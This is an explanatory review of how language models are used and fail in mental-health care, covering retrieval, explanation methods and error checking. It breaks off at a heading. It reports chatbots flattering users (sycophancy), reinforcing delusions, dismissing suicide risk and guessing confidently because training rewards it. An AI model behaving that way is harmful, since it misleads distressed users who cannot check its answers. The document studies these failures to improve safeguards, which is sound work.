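# Retrieval, explanation and error checking as safeguards for language models in mental-health care

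## How language models are used in mental-health care and how they fail

A language model learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce replies word by word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models. People ask them about depression, medication and suicidal thoughts, and clinicians use them to look up treatments, screen messages and draft records. Many of the replies are good, but some are wrong or incomplete, and readers can't tell this from the wording. Researchers disagree about which safeguards would help.

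Many Americans already use AI tools for mental-health support. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 American adults in February and March 2026 and found that 16% had used an AI tool for mental-health information or advice in the past year. The share was 28% among people aged 18 to 29. It was also higher among uninsured people (30%) than insured people (14%). Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports a lower figure, one in ten adults, from a survey in February 2026. Much of the gap is probably due to Pew's narrower question, which asked about "emotional support or advice". In KFF's poll, 9% of respondents had talked through personal concerns with an AI tool as they might with a companion, which is close to Pew's figure.

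### How a language model produces text

Developers train a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run it over an enormous collection of text and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts well which word, or fragment of a word, comes next. To write a reply, the software computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats. After the words "The usual starting dose of sertraline is", the number 50 gets a high probability because many documents continue that way. This procedure doesn't include looking up the dose, and the same procedure can produce well-formed sentences about both real and imaginary drugs.

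*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining produces plausible falsehoods even when the training text contains none. It shows that a freshly pretrained model's error rate when writing sentences is at least roughly twice its error rate at the easier task of sorting sentences into valid and invalid. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help it predict another person's. For such arbitrary facts, the expected error rate is at least the share that appear only once in the training text, so if 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. By the same reasoning, a model ought to be more reliable on the standard treatments for depression, which thousands of documents repeat, than on a rare drug interaction or a local clinic's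 phone number.

The second stage, post-training, turns the raw model into an assistant, largely by rewarding the replies that human raters or automated graders prefer. It removes many errors, but the rewards can also favour guessing. Most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstention (declining to answer or passing the case to a person).

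The proposed remedy is to announce a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, an answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1−p) × t/(1−t) on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and guessing has a positive expected score only above 90% confidence. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training can reward a model for sounding sure.

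### Four uses, and who could catch a mistake

Language models are most widely used in mental-health care to answer patients' questions. A new mother might ask a chatbot whether her low mood is postpartum depression or exhaustion. She may well get a sound answer. *The Opportunities and Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health* (Lawrence, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) cites a test in which physicians gave ChatGPT's answers on postpartum depression an average of 3.93 out of 4 for clinical accuracy. But if the answer is bad, she is the only person who sees it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues, 2026) warns primary-care doctors that patients may mistake chatbot output for professional advice and may be unable to judge its accuracy.

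When a chatbot gives bad advice, often nobody else gets a chance to correct it. Only 42% of the people in KFF's poll who had used AI for mental health went on to see a mental-health professional. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) estimates that about 8.2 million Americans aged 12 to 21 sought mental-health advice from chatbots in 2025, and 63% of those users had told no one. *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reports a small British Psychological Society poll of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists, in which 88% were concerned about the lack of clinical oversight and 87% about inaccurate information.

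Clinicians also ask models for advice on treatment. A psychiatrist might type in the history of a patient whose depression has not improved on two drugs and ask what to try next. The psychiatrist is trained to judge the answer and can check it against the patient's record and with the patient, and a pharmacist may still stop a dangerous combination. This protection fails when the clinician accepts a wrong suggestion, which researchers call overreliance, and a wrong suggestion is easier to accept when other parts of the output are right. Lawrence and colleagues report that Med-PaLM 2, an early medical model from Google, named the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of a set of psychiatric case studies, but correctly judged whether a case involved a second diagnosis or a diagnostic modifier only 20% of the time. Models have improved a great deal since, but a clinician who sees that the main diagnosis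 is right may still have little reason to doubt the rest.

In the third use, detecting risk or symptoms, a model reads text that people wrote for some other purpose. A health service might use one to scan the messages patients send through its website and prioritize any that suggest suicide risk. Staff can dismiss false alarms when they read the flagged messages, but an urgent message that the model misses stays in the ordinary queue. Recall, the share of real cases that the system catches, is therefore the key measure. When Med-PaLM 2 was tested on clinical interviews, it identified only 30% of the people who had post-traumatic stress disorder, though it correctly cleared 98% of those who did not. In another early test that Lawrence and colleagues cite, ChatGPT rated the suicide risk in a set of written cases lower than mental-health professionals did.

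Writing notes seems the most harmless of the four uses, but it can leave a warning sign out of the patient's file. A program records a therapy session and drafts the entry for the file. Suppose the patient mentions in passing that she has been saving up her tablets, and the draft reads only "low mood, poor sleep". The therapist can correct the draft if she reads it while she still remembers the session, but a colleague who was not there and opens the file six months later cannot. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association, whose talk appears in FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), expects that such "AI scribes" may evolve toward diagnostic roles.

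Regulators have authorised few of these tools. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, including software that diagnoses or treats illness. According to the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI by November 2025, none of them for mental health. Most mental-health apps on sale count as wellness products and reach the public without FDA review.

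### Hallucinations, omissions and confident errors

A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026) gives a made-up example in which a user asks which medication doctors commonly prescribe for anxiety. The chatbot recommends "Anxiolyze-500" and adds that over 80% of psychiatrists choose it as first-line treatment. Both the drug and the statistic are invented. A false claim about a real drug is also a hallucination.

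An omission occurs when a reply leaves out something it needed to be safe. In a second exchange from Hussain and colleagues, a user who has been having thoughts of self-harm asks what to do, and the chatbot suggests talking to a trusted friend or relative. The advice is reasonable, but the reply doesn't give a crisis line, mention emergency services, ask about immediate danger or refer the user to a professional. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (Ni, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) counts such a reply as a failure even though the user never asked for a phone number. Finding an omission therefore requires deciding beforehand what a safe reply to this person must include, because that can't be determined from the text of the reply. In Ni and colleagues' test, omissions were about twice as common as hallucinations.

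In a briefing paper for a 2025 meeting, FDA staff warned that a device may "confabulate" (hallucinate) or fail to relay important medical information. Slides that the FDA (2025) prepared for the same meeting list missing a crisis, or responding inadequately to one, among the hazards of AI therapy devices.

A confident error is a hallucination, an omission or a wrong recommendation that comes without any sign of doubt. For example, a man who takes lithium for bipolar disorder might ask a chatbot what would help his sore back. The chatbot answers that ibuprofen is safe and that he should take it with food, but ibuprofen can raise the amount of lithium in his blood to toxic levels. A line such as "check with a pharmacist first, because some painkillers interact with lithium" would give him a reason to pause. The tip about food makes the wrong answer more convincing, because a careful adviser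 would add that sort of detail. Omissions are nearly always confident errors, because the reply contains no statement about the missing information that could be hedged.

### Stated confidence, internal probability and tone

If a reply ends with "I am 90% sure", that number is the model's stated confidence, which is generated in the same way as the rest of the reply. The internal probabilities are the figures that the software computes for each possible next word. Developers can often read them, but the person at the chat window normally cannot. Tone comes from wording, such as the choice between "definitely" and "possibly", or between a flat instruction and a suggestion. The three can differ. For example, a reply may sound brisk and certain even though the drug name it gives was only slightly more probable than several others.

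Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Kalai and colleagues use the standard example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days for which she forecast an 80% chance of rain. Researchers apply the same test to a model's internal probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after post-training with reinforcement learning. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their uncertainty. So the system often contains information about its uncertainty that people don't see when they use a chatbot in the ordinary way.

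A model's confidence is harder to use in a clinic than the multiple-choice results suggest. In free text, a low probability may reflect doubt about the facts or only a choice between two phrasings, such as "sertraline" and "an SSRI" (the class of drug sertraline belongs to). Even a well-calibrated model is wrong on 20% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Confidence measures also cover only what a reply says, not what it leaves out. The reply may sound assured in all of these cases. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the FDA's advisory committee that models fail to recognise incorrect or impossible questions while still expressing high confidence.

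### Why mental health is harder than most of medicine

A doctor who doubts what a chatbot wrote about diabetes can order a blood test, but psychiatry has few such tests. Rebecca Haigler of the consultancy Healthsperien told the FDA's committee that mental health lacks clear biomarkers, though some companies are trying to develop them, for instance from patients' voices. Diagnosis depends mostly on what patients report and how they behave, and a text chatbot has only what they type. If someone asks for help with depression without mentioning a manic episode three years ago, the reply may suit ordinary depression but be dangerous for them, because antidepressants can trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder. Ni and colleagues also found that failures were more frequent when the account of the user's situation was longer and harder to read, as a frightened person's message may well be.

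The right answer is also harder to establish. Hussain and colleagues point out that judging a therapeutic reply means judging its empathy, appropriateness and respect for professional boundaries, which no one can look up, and that even trained professionals disagreed. Any score for a safeguard therefore depends partly on who judges the replies.

Someone in despair is less able to double-check a dose or notice that a phone number is missing. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half.

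Some of the harm doesn't involve factual claims. Lawrence and colleagues cite chatbots that dismissed suicide risk and others that encouraged dieting and weight loss. Becker also worried about sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Two academics at the same meeting, including William Agnew's colleague Desmond Ong, presented evidence that models can reinforce delusions.

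If a man writes that his neighbours are watching him through the walls, and the model replies that this sounds frightening and he is right to protect himself, the reply contains no medical statement to check.

### The proposed safeguards

Retrieval-augmented generation (retrieval) searches a collection of vetted documents, such as treatment guidelines, and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. Explanation methods have the model write out its reasons, or use separate software to estimate what influenced the output, so that a reader can judge whether to accept it. Error checking uses a second model, a statistical measure of uncertainty or a human reviewer to check the reply before it reaches the person who would act on it. Sceptics argue that all three methods address the wrong failures, because a reply can do serious harm without containing a false sentence.

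## The case for grounding answers in clinical sources

When a closed-book model (one that answers from training alone) gets a prescribing rule wrong, nobody can edit the rule directly. It is spread across billions of numbers in the model, and changing it dependably takes more training. Retrieval keeps the facts in ordinary documents, which clinicians can vet in advance and readers can look up afterwards. It also lets developers update a chatbot's knowledge without retraining the model, which is a reason Dutta, Mruthyunjaya and colleagues (2025) give in *Mentalic Net* for using it in their support chatbot.

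The rules on valproate, a drug for bipolar disorder and epilepsy, show why updating matters. Of the babies exposed to it in the womb, 11% may be born with malformations, and 30 to 40% may later have developmental disorders. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for the UK, lists each change to its bipolar guideline in *Update information*. In February 2020, NICE restricted valproate for women and girls who could become pregnant. In December 2023, it added that nobody under 55, male or female, should start the drug unless two specialists independently agree that no other treatment works or that the reproductive risks don't apply. It revised the advice on use in men in September 2025. A model's training text may well contain many copies of the older rules and few of the newest. With retrieval, someone can replace the outdated passage,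 and the next answer can draw on the new one.

Retrieval also helps with the rare, arbitrary facts that Kalai and colleagues expect models to get wrong. Restating a fact from the prompt is easier for a model than recalling it. *Retrieval Augmented Generation System for Mental Health Information* (2025) goes further and presents outside sources as a way to ensure accuracy and reliability. How far they do so depends on the system, starting with the documents it uses.

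### Choosing documents and cutting them into passages

Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, built a system that answers questions from NICE guidelines. They downloaded 2,164 documents in July 2025 and kept the 300 most comprehensive, which average 9,611 words. Such a copy must be updated regularly, because one made that July would have been out of date on valproate within seven weeks.

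Other developers fill their collections with different material. Dutta and colleagues combined text from public-health websites with counselling dialogues, some of them written by an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Tell Me* (Ahalpara, 2026) used questions from counselling clients and therapist-like replies. Such material may help a chatbot sound supportive, but it doesn't have the authority of a clinical guideline. Readers can therefore infer little about a chatbot's accuracy from the phrase "grounded in a knowledge base" unless they know what the knowledge base contains.

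The next step is to cut the documents into passages short enough to search and fit in a prompt. Lewis and colleagues first cut at headings. They then split any piece longer than 600 tokens (words or word fragments), with neighbours overlapping by 50 tokens, and merged pieces shorter than 200 tokens. This gave them 10,195 passages. Ahalpara used 128-token passages, and Dutta and colleagues used 600-character passages with no overlap.

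Where a document is cut into passages can affect safety. NICE's *Bipolar disorder* (2025) recommends that clinicians warn people on lithium "not to take over-the-counter non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs", the group of painkillers that includes ibuprofen (recommendation 1.10.18). A cut at a fixed length could leave "not to take" at the end of one passage and the name of the drugs at the start of the next, so that neither passage would be much use to someone asking about painkillers.

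### Indexing and scoring

To search thousands of passages quickly, the software prepares an index in advance. A keyword index records which words each passage contains and how often. The standard way to score passages from such an index is a formula called BM25:

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) × [ f(q, D) × (k₁ + 1) ] / [ f(q, D) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| / avgdl) ]

Here Q is the question and D is a passage. Σ means that the software calculates the expression for each word q in the question and adds the results. f(q, D) is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, |D| is the passage's length in words, and avgdl is the average length of all passages. k₁ controls how much repetition counts, and b controls how strongly the formula penalises long passages. *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025) gives typical values of 1.5 for k₁ and 0.75 for b. With those values, in a passage of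 average length, a word that occurs once counts 1.00, a word that occurs twice counts 1.43, and a word can never count more than 2.50, however often it occurs.

IDF stands for inverse document frequency, which gives rare words more weight:

IDF(q) = ln( (N − n(q) + 0.5) / (n(q) + 0.5) + 1 )

N is the total number of passages, n(q) is the number that contain the word, and ln is the natural logarithm. If 60 of the 10,195 passages contain "lithium", its weight is about 5.1, while a word that occurs in 3,000 passages has a weight of about 1.2.

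Suppose a patient asks, "I take lithium. Is ibuprofen safe for a headache?" NICE's recommendation mentions lithium twice but doesn't contain "ibuprofen" or "headache". It scores about 7.3 if it forms a passage of average length. A passage that recommends ibuprofen for headaches without mentioning lithium scores about 9.1 if "ibuprofen" is as rare as "lithium" and "headache" occurs in 200 passages. Keyword search would therefore rank the passage recommending ibuprofen above NICE's warning against it.

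The usual remedy is to search by meaning as well. A second kind of model, called an embedding model, turns each passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The best one that Lewis and colleagues tested produces 2,048 numbers per passage. The software converts the question in the same way and compares the two vectors by cosine similarity:

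cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

In this formula, q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. To get q · d, the software multiplies the first number in q by the first in d, the second by the second and so on, then adds the products. ‖q‖ and ‖d‖ are the lengths of the vectors, each the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, a question at (0.8, 0.6) and a passage at (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, since both vectors have length 1. An embedding model can place "ibuprofen" close to "non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs" although the two share no words.

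A high similarity score shows that a passage is on the right topic, but the passage may still mean that the answer to the question is no. Lewis and colleagues give an example of a good match, in which the question is whether to consider a clot-dissolving treatment for someone who has had symptoms for the past month. The matching passage, with a similarity of 0.95, recommends considering it for people who have had symptoms for less than 14 days. The model that writes the answer still has to take this time limit into account.

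In their tests on 7,901 questions, the keyword formula put the right passage first for 48% and the best embedding model did so for 72%. They then combined the two rankings by giving each passage w / (k + rank) points from each method, where w is the method's weight and k is a constant that limits the advantage of first place. This alone didn't put the right passage first more often. When they added a reranker, a slower model that processes the question together with each of the leading passages, the right passage came first for 81% of questions and was in the top ten for 99.1%. Patients' own questions would probably be harder to match, because a model had written the test questions from the passages.

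### From the top passages to a cited answer

The system then passes the best few passages to the language model. Lewis and colleagues use ten, Dutta and colleagues use six, and Ahalpara uses three. Passing more passages makes it less likely that the crucial one is missing, but also brings in more irrelevant text.

For the lithium question, suppose the collection also includes NHS's *Cautions with other medicines*, a page for patients that names ibuprofen among the drugs that can change lithium levels. This page contains both "lithium" and "ibuprofen", so even keyword search ranks it highly. The software puts the passages, here in paraphrase, into a prompt such as this:

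> Answer the question using only the passages below. Name the source of each claim. If the passages don't answer the question, say you found no relevant guidance.
>
> Passage A, from NICE, recommendation 1.10.18: Warn people on lithium against buying non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs over the counter. Avoid prescribing these drugs to people with bipolar disorder if possible. Anyone who is prescribed one should take it regularly, not as needed, and be monitored monthly until the lithium level is stable, then every three months.
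>
> Passage B, from the NHS page on lithium and other medicines: Non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, including aspirin and ibuprofen, can change the level of lithium in the blood. Always check with a doctor before starting or stopping a medicine.
>
> Question: I take lithium. Is ibuprofen safe for a headache?

A good answer would tell someone on lithium not to take ibuprofen unless their doctor has agreed to it. It would cite the NHS page, which lists ibuprofen among the medicines that can change the lithium level in the blood, and NICE recommendation 1.10.18, which warns people on lithium against buying this type of painkiller over the counter. It would also tell them to ask their doctor or pharmacist what they can take instead.

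The patient can open both pages and check. An error here can be fatal. Medsafe (2017), New Zealand's medicines regulator, describes a 72-year-old woman with impaired kidneys who was stable on lithium until she also received one of these painkillers, and who then died of lithium toxicity.

The answer doesn't recommend another painkiller, because neither passage names one and the prompt forbids outside knowledge. That rule excludes invented claims, but also true and useful information that the search didn't find. If the patient doesn't mention lithium and the system can't see his medical record, it may well retrieve ordinary headache advice and cite it correctly.

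Lewis and colleagues put 70 questions based on the guidelines to several models and had another model judge whether the passages supported each claim in the answers. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99.5% with retrieval and about 35% without it. The comparison somewhat favors retrieval, since an answer written without it can be correct without matching the chosen passage. Seven clinicians from Britain's National Health Service then graded the answers of two retrieval systems, one built on GPT-4.1 and the other on o4-mini. The GPT-4.1 system scored 98.7% for accuracy, and each clinician marked on average one of its 70 answers as unsafe. The average for o4-mini was three, despite its nearly perfect score for source support.

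### Variants of retrieval

The simplest variant skips the search and puts a whole guideline in the prompt. Some current models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, enough for even NICE's 47-page bipolar guideline. If someone has picked the right guideline, the prompt will contain the crucial sentence, though it may be one among thousands. The 300 guidelines together run to nearly three million words, too many for any of the models that Lewis and colleagues used.

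Lewis and colleagues describe a more cautious design, a chatbot that can only display exact text from University College London Hospital's guidelines. In a test on six small documents, it found all the critical information. This design prevents the chatbot from inventing text, but also from adapting the guidelines' wording to the patient's question.

Ordinary retrieval ranks passages by similarity to the question, so a background paragraph can outrank a formal recommendation. *ClinicBot* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) describes a system that ranks passages by clinical authority instead. It answers questions about diabetes from the American Diabetes Association's guideline. The system picks the relevant section, then gathers formal recommendations first, tables of diagnostic criteria second and explanatory text last. A model then checks the draft answer and rejects any claim that doesn't cite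 a particular recommendation or table row, and any numerical threshold that doesn't exactly match the source. When the section contains too little evidence, the system declines to answer.

ClinicBot answered 30 test questions. Nineteen answers were fully correct, ten were correct but left out minor details, and one was wrong. The reported accuracy of 96% counts the ten incomplete answers as correct. The paper's demonstration also contains a mistake. A clinician asks about a man with a fasting blood glucose of 130 mg/dL. The system retrieves a recommendation that defines prediabetes as 100 to 125, but answers that 130 indicates prediabetes. The man's reading is above that range and above the usual diabetes threshold of 126. Checking that the numbers in an answer match the source doesn't establish that the patient's number falls within the range. A busy clinician might trust this error more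 because it is stated confidently and has a genuine citation.

Another approach stores knowledge as a graph, a network of items joined by labelled links. "Ibuprofen" might link to "non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug", which in turn links to "raises lithium levels". Software can follow these links to connect ibuprofen with lithium even when no single passage mentions both. *Neurosymbolic Retrievers for Retrieval-augmented Generation* (2026) applies the idea to mental-health follow-up sessions. Its graph connects symptoms, conditions and questionnaires, including the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety. A further layer follows the order of questions in these questionnaires, so that the assistant asks about each symptom at the right point. This could help prevent omissions, because the sequence includes the required questions even if the patient doesn't raise the subject. But somebody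 has to build the graph, and the software can't use links that are missing from it.

Retrieval can also supply worked examples instead of facts. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) uses both BM25 and cosine similarity to find examples for a prompt. In mental health, these might be earlier messages that therapists have labelled. If a new message reads, "I can't breathe and my heart won't slow down", the system could find similar messages labelled as panic attacks, and the model could use those labels as a guide when it labels the new one.

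### The Wysa study

Wysa, a company that runs a mental-health chatbot, tested this last approach on messages to its own service. Gupta, Surolia and colleagues published the results in July 2026 in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health*. They used anonymised conversations and synthetic ones based on real conversations. Wysa's therapists assigned each message to one of seven categories: illegal activity, harm towards others, abuse towards a child, panic attack, trauma, prompt injection (an attempt to manipulate the chatbot) and no risk. The researchers used a smaller part of the data as the collection of examples and the rest as the test set.

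Six models labelled the same 1,680 messages twice, once with retrieved examples and once without. The table gives each model's accuracy, how many wrong labels retrieval corrected and how many correct labels it made wrong.

| Model | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Labels corrected | Labels made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 48.3% | 72.7% | 535 | 124 |
| o4-mini | 71.4% | 79.2% | 212 | 81 |
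| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.1% | 82.0% | 154 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.1% | 82.6% | 184 | 76 |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.5% | 80.1% | 114 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.0% | 77.0% | 172 | 189 |

If retrieval had no effect, the last two columns would be about equal. For the first four models, the difference is far too large to be due to chance. GPT-5 mini's small gain could be due to chance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't improve at all.

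GPT-4.1 nano, the weakest model, gained the most. Without retrieval it recognised four of the 148 messages about child abuse, a recall of 2.7%, and labelled almost all the others as harmless. With retrieval it recognised 74, a recall of 50.0%, but still missed the other half. Precision for this category rose from 66.7% to 79.6%, so a smaller share of the messages it assigned to this category were false alarms. Its recall for panic attacks rose from 16.3% to 73.6%.

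Some of the other gains came with many more false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall for panic attacks rose from 56.3% to 86.1%, but its precision fell from 90.7% to 63.5%, so more than a third of its panic-attack labels were wrong. It also put a quarter of the harmless messages in a risk category, up from a tenth. A service that receives 10,000 harmless messages a day would have about 1,500 more false alarms daily. Gupta and colleagues consider the tradeoff acceptable because a false alarm at Wysa leads to a helpline suggestion, whereas someone whose crisis goes undetected gets no escalation. This argument is reasonable for an app that suggests helplines but weaker for a clinic where staff must read every flagged message.

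The study's most serious gap concerns self-harm. The abstract names self-harm as an example category, but the published list of seven omits it, and the paper reports no result for it. The figures therefore don't show whether retrieval helps a model recognise a suicidal user, which is probably the most important thing such a system has to do.

All five authors work for Wysa, and the company's own therapists decided which labels were correct. That doesn't make the results wrong, and the paper reports the model that failed to improve. But the examples and the test messages came from the same service, so the gains may be smaller for people who write differently. The test also left out Wysa's other protections, such as rule-based filters and human review, so the figures don't describe how the whole product performs.

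Gupta and colleagues conclude that retrieval helps most where a model's knowledge is weakest. The table broadly fits this, though Claude Sonnet 4 gained more than its starting point would suggest. All six models date from 2025, and stronger models may gain less. Retrieved examples also sometimes led the larger models to change a correct label. One response, which *When Retrieval Helps* (2026) studies for mental-health questions, is to retrieve only when it is likely to help.

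### A test of outdated knowledge

Retrieval seems well suited to recommending mental-health apps, because apps appear, change and vanish faster than developers retrain models. In *Large language model enabled mental health app recommendations using structured datasets*, Prasad, Khan and Pei (2025) compared four models with and without a list of 55 apps from Google's app store. They asked for five apps that might help with each of four conditions (depression, anxiety, ADHD and insomnia), which gave 20 recommendations per model. Without the list, 60% of Claude 4 Sonnet's recommendations were correct, compared with 65% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 70% for Gemma 2 and 75% for GPT-4o. With the list, all four models scored 100%.

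The perfect score was easy to achieve because the researchers had chosen the 55 apps by the same two criteria that made a recommendation count as correct: the app's description named the condition, and its user reviews were favourable. The software also removed every app without a label for the condition in question before the model received the list. Only five apps on the list were for insomnia, so a model asked for five had only to repeat them. The result shows that models will stick to a short approved list, which is useful if the list is good. The apps may still not work, since favourable reviews aren't clinical evidence.

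The study by Prasad and colleagues is also only a partial test of outdated knowledge. They mention outdated information as one cause of the closed-book errors, alongside generic suggestions and apps that didn't target the condition, but they don't count how many errors each caused. The list can also go out of date, because developers rewrite their app descriptions and new reviews come in. The researchers left post-traumatic stress disorder out of the test because only one app met the criteria.

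## The case for making models explain their outputs

A citation lets a reader check a general fact, such as whether ibuprofen is safe with lithium. It is less useful when a model assesses one person. If a model flags a patient's message as a sign of high suicide risk, no guideline can confirm that this patient is in danger, so the clinician needs to know what in the message caused the flag.

Suppose a patient writes, "I feel hopeless about finding a flat. I'm saying goodbye to everyone on Friday," and a program puts the risk at 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. A nurse who sees only the number can accept it or ignore it. If the program also highlights "hopeless" and "goodbye", a nurse who knows that the patient is moving to another city can see that it may have misread the message and ask the patient. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) make the same argument in *Why Should I Trust You?* with software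 that predicts flu. The software lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can compare this list with what she knows about the patient.

Explanations can also reveal faults in a model that scores well on tests. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish online discussion posts about Christianity from those about atheism, and it classified 94% of the test posts correctly. The explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. In a mental-health service, explanations might likewise reveal that a classifier raises its risk estimate whenever a message contains the word "gay", even if the message is about a holiday. This fault would barely affect test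 accuracy if few test messages contained the word.

A clinician who sends a crisis team to someone's home has to justify the decision to the patient and to colleagues, and a score of 0.90 doesn't include any reasons. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The 3rd IEEE BigData Challenge Cup*, note that clinicians look for specific signs, such as past self-harm or family support, and argue that professionals can make assessments others can audit when a model returns this evidence. If the model gives reasons, the patient can also contest them. According to Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, the European Union's data-protection regulation was the first to set out a legal "right to explanation".

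### Estimating the influence of each word

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that examines the model after it has produced its output. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, does this without looking inside the model. The software makes many copies of the message, deletes different words from each and records the model's output for every copy. It then gives each word a weight, so that adding up the weights of the words in a copy roughly reproduces the model's output. The best weights are those that minimise this sum:

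Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]²

Here z is an altered copy of the message, f(z) is the model's output for that copy, and g(z) is the estimate from the word weights. π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original, so the estimate mainly has to be good for messages like the original. The software also limits the number of weighted words, because hundreds would be too hard to interpret.

LIME can work with outputs that are probabilities or just a yes or no, but it needs a lot of them. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies of the input in one timing test. LIME chooses the copies at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that the resulting explanation is uncertain.

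SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among the players who produced it. In this case the players are words. The software adds the words one at a time and notes how much each changes the output. Since the change can depend on which words are already there, it averages over every possible order:

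φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

φᵢ is the share of word i, F is the set of all the words, and S is a set of words that come before i. |S| and |F| are the numbers of words in those sets, and an exclamation mark means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The last bracket is the change when i joins S, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the words in S come first.

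Suppose that only "hopeless" and "goodbye" affect the risk score in the nurse's example. The risk is 0.10 with neither word, 0.30 with "hopeless" alone, 0.40 with "goodbye" alone and 0.90 with both. There are two possible orders:

| Order | "Hopeless" adds | "Goodbye" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "Hopeless" first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |
| "Goodbye" first | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 |
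| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The shares sum to 0.80, the rise from 0.10 to 0.90. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive shares that have this property, assign zero to absent words, and never reduce a word's share when the model changes to depend more on that word. LIME doesn't guarantee local accuracy. If it gave all four versions of this message equal weight, it would also assign shares of 0.35 and 0.45, but its estimate for the full message would be 0.825 instead of 0.90.

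The shares are easy to misread. Without "goodbye", the model's output is 0.30, but a nurse who learns that the word refers to a move might subtract its share and conclude that the risk is 0.45. The two words add 0.20 and 0.30 separately and a further 0.30 when they appear together, and the Shapley calculation splits that further 0.30 equally between them. To find the score without "goodbye", the nurse needs a counterfactual explanation, which shows how the output changes when the input does. *Explainable machine learning for suicide risk assessment using social media data* (Mokheleli, Makaba and colleagues, 2026) covers counterfactual explanations as well as LIME and SHAP.

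Two words require four outputs, but 30 words would require more than a billion. A version called Kernel SHAP tries only some combinations of words and estimates the shares from those. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that such estimates rely on simplifying assumptions, including that the features (here, the words) are independent of one another. Words in a sentence are not independent, and deleting them at random produces fragments that no patient would write.

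LIME and SHAP also need a single output to explain, such as a risk classifier's score, so they suit risk detection better than conversation. To use them on a chatbot's three-paragraph answer about lithium, a developer would first have to choose something to measure, such as the probability of the word "safe".

### Attention weights

Some explanations use figures from inside the model. Most language models process text with a calculation called attention, which determines how much each word draws on the others:

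Z = softmax( QKᵀ / √d ) V

For every word, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V are tables of these lists, and d is the length of a query. QKᵀ compares each query with each key, and a high score means one word is relevant to another. Softmax converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model then uses these weights to average the values.

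A developer can display a model's attention weights as a heat map, with the most heavily weighted words in the darkest colour. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already calculated the weights. But a large model calculates attention many times in every layer, with different weights each time, and later layers work on mixtures of words. Researchers still disagree about whether the weights explain a decision.

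### Quotations and written reasons

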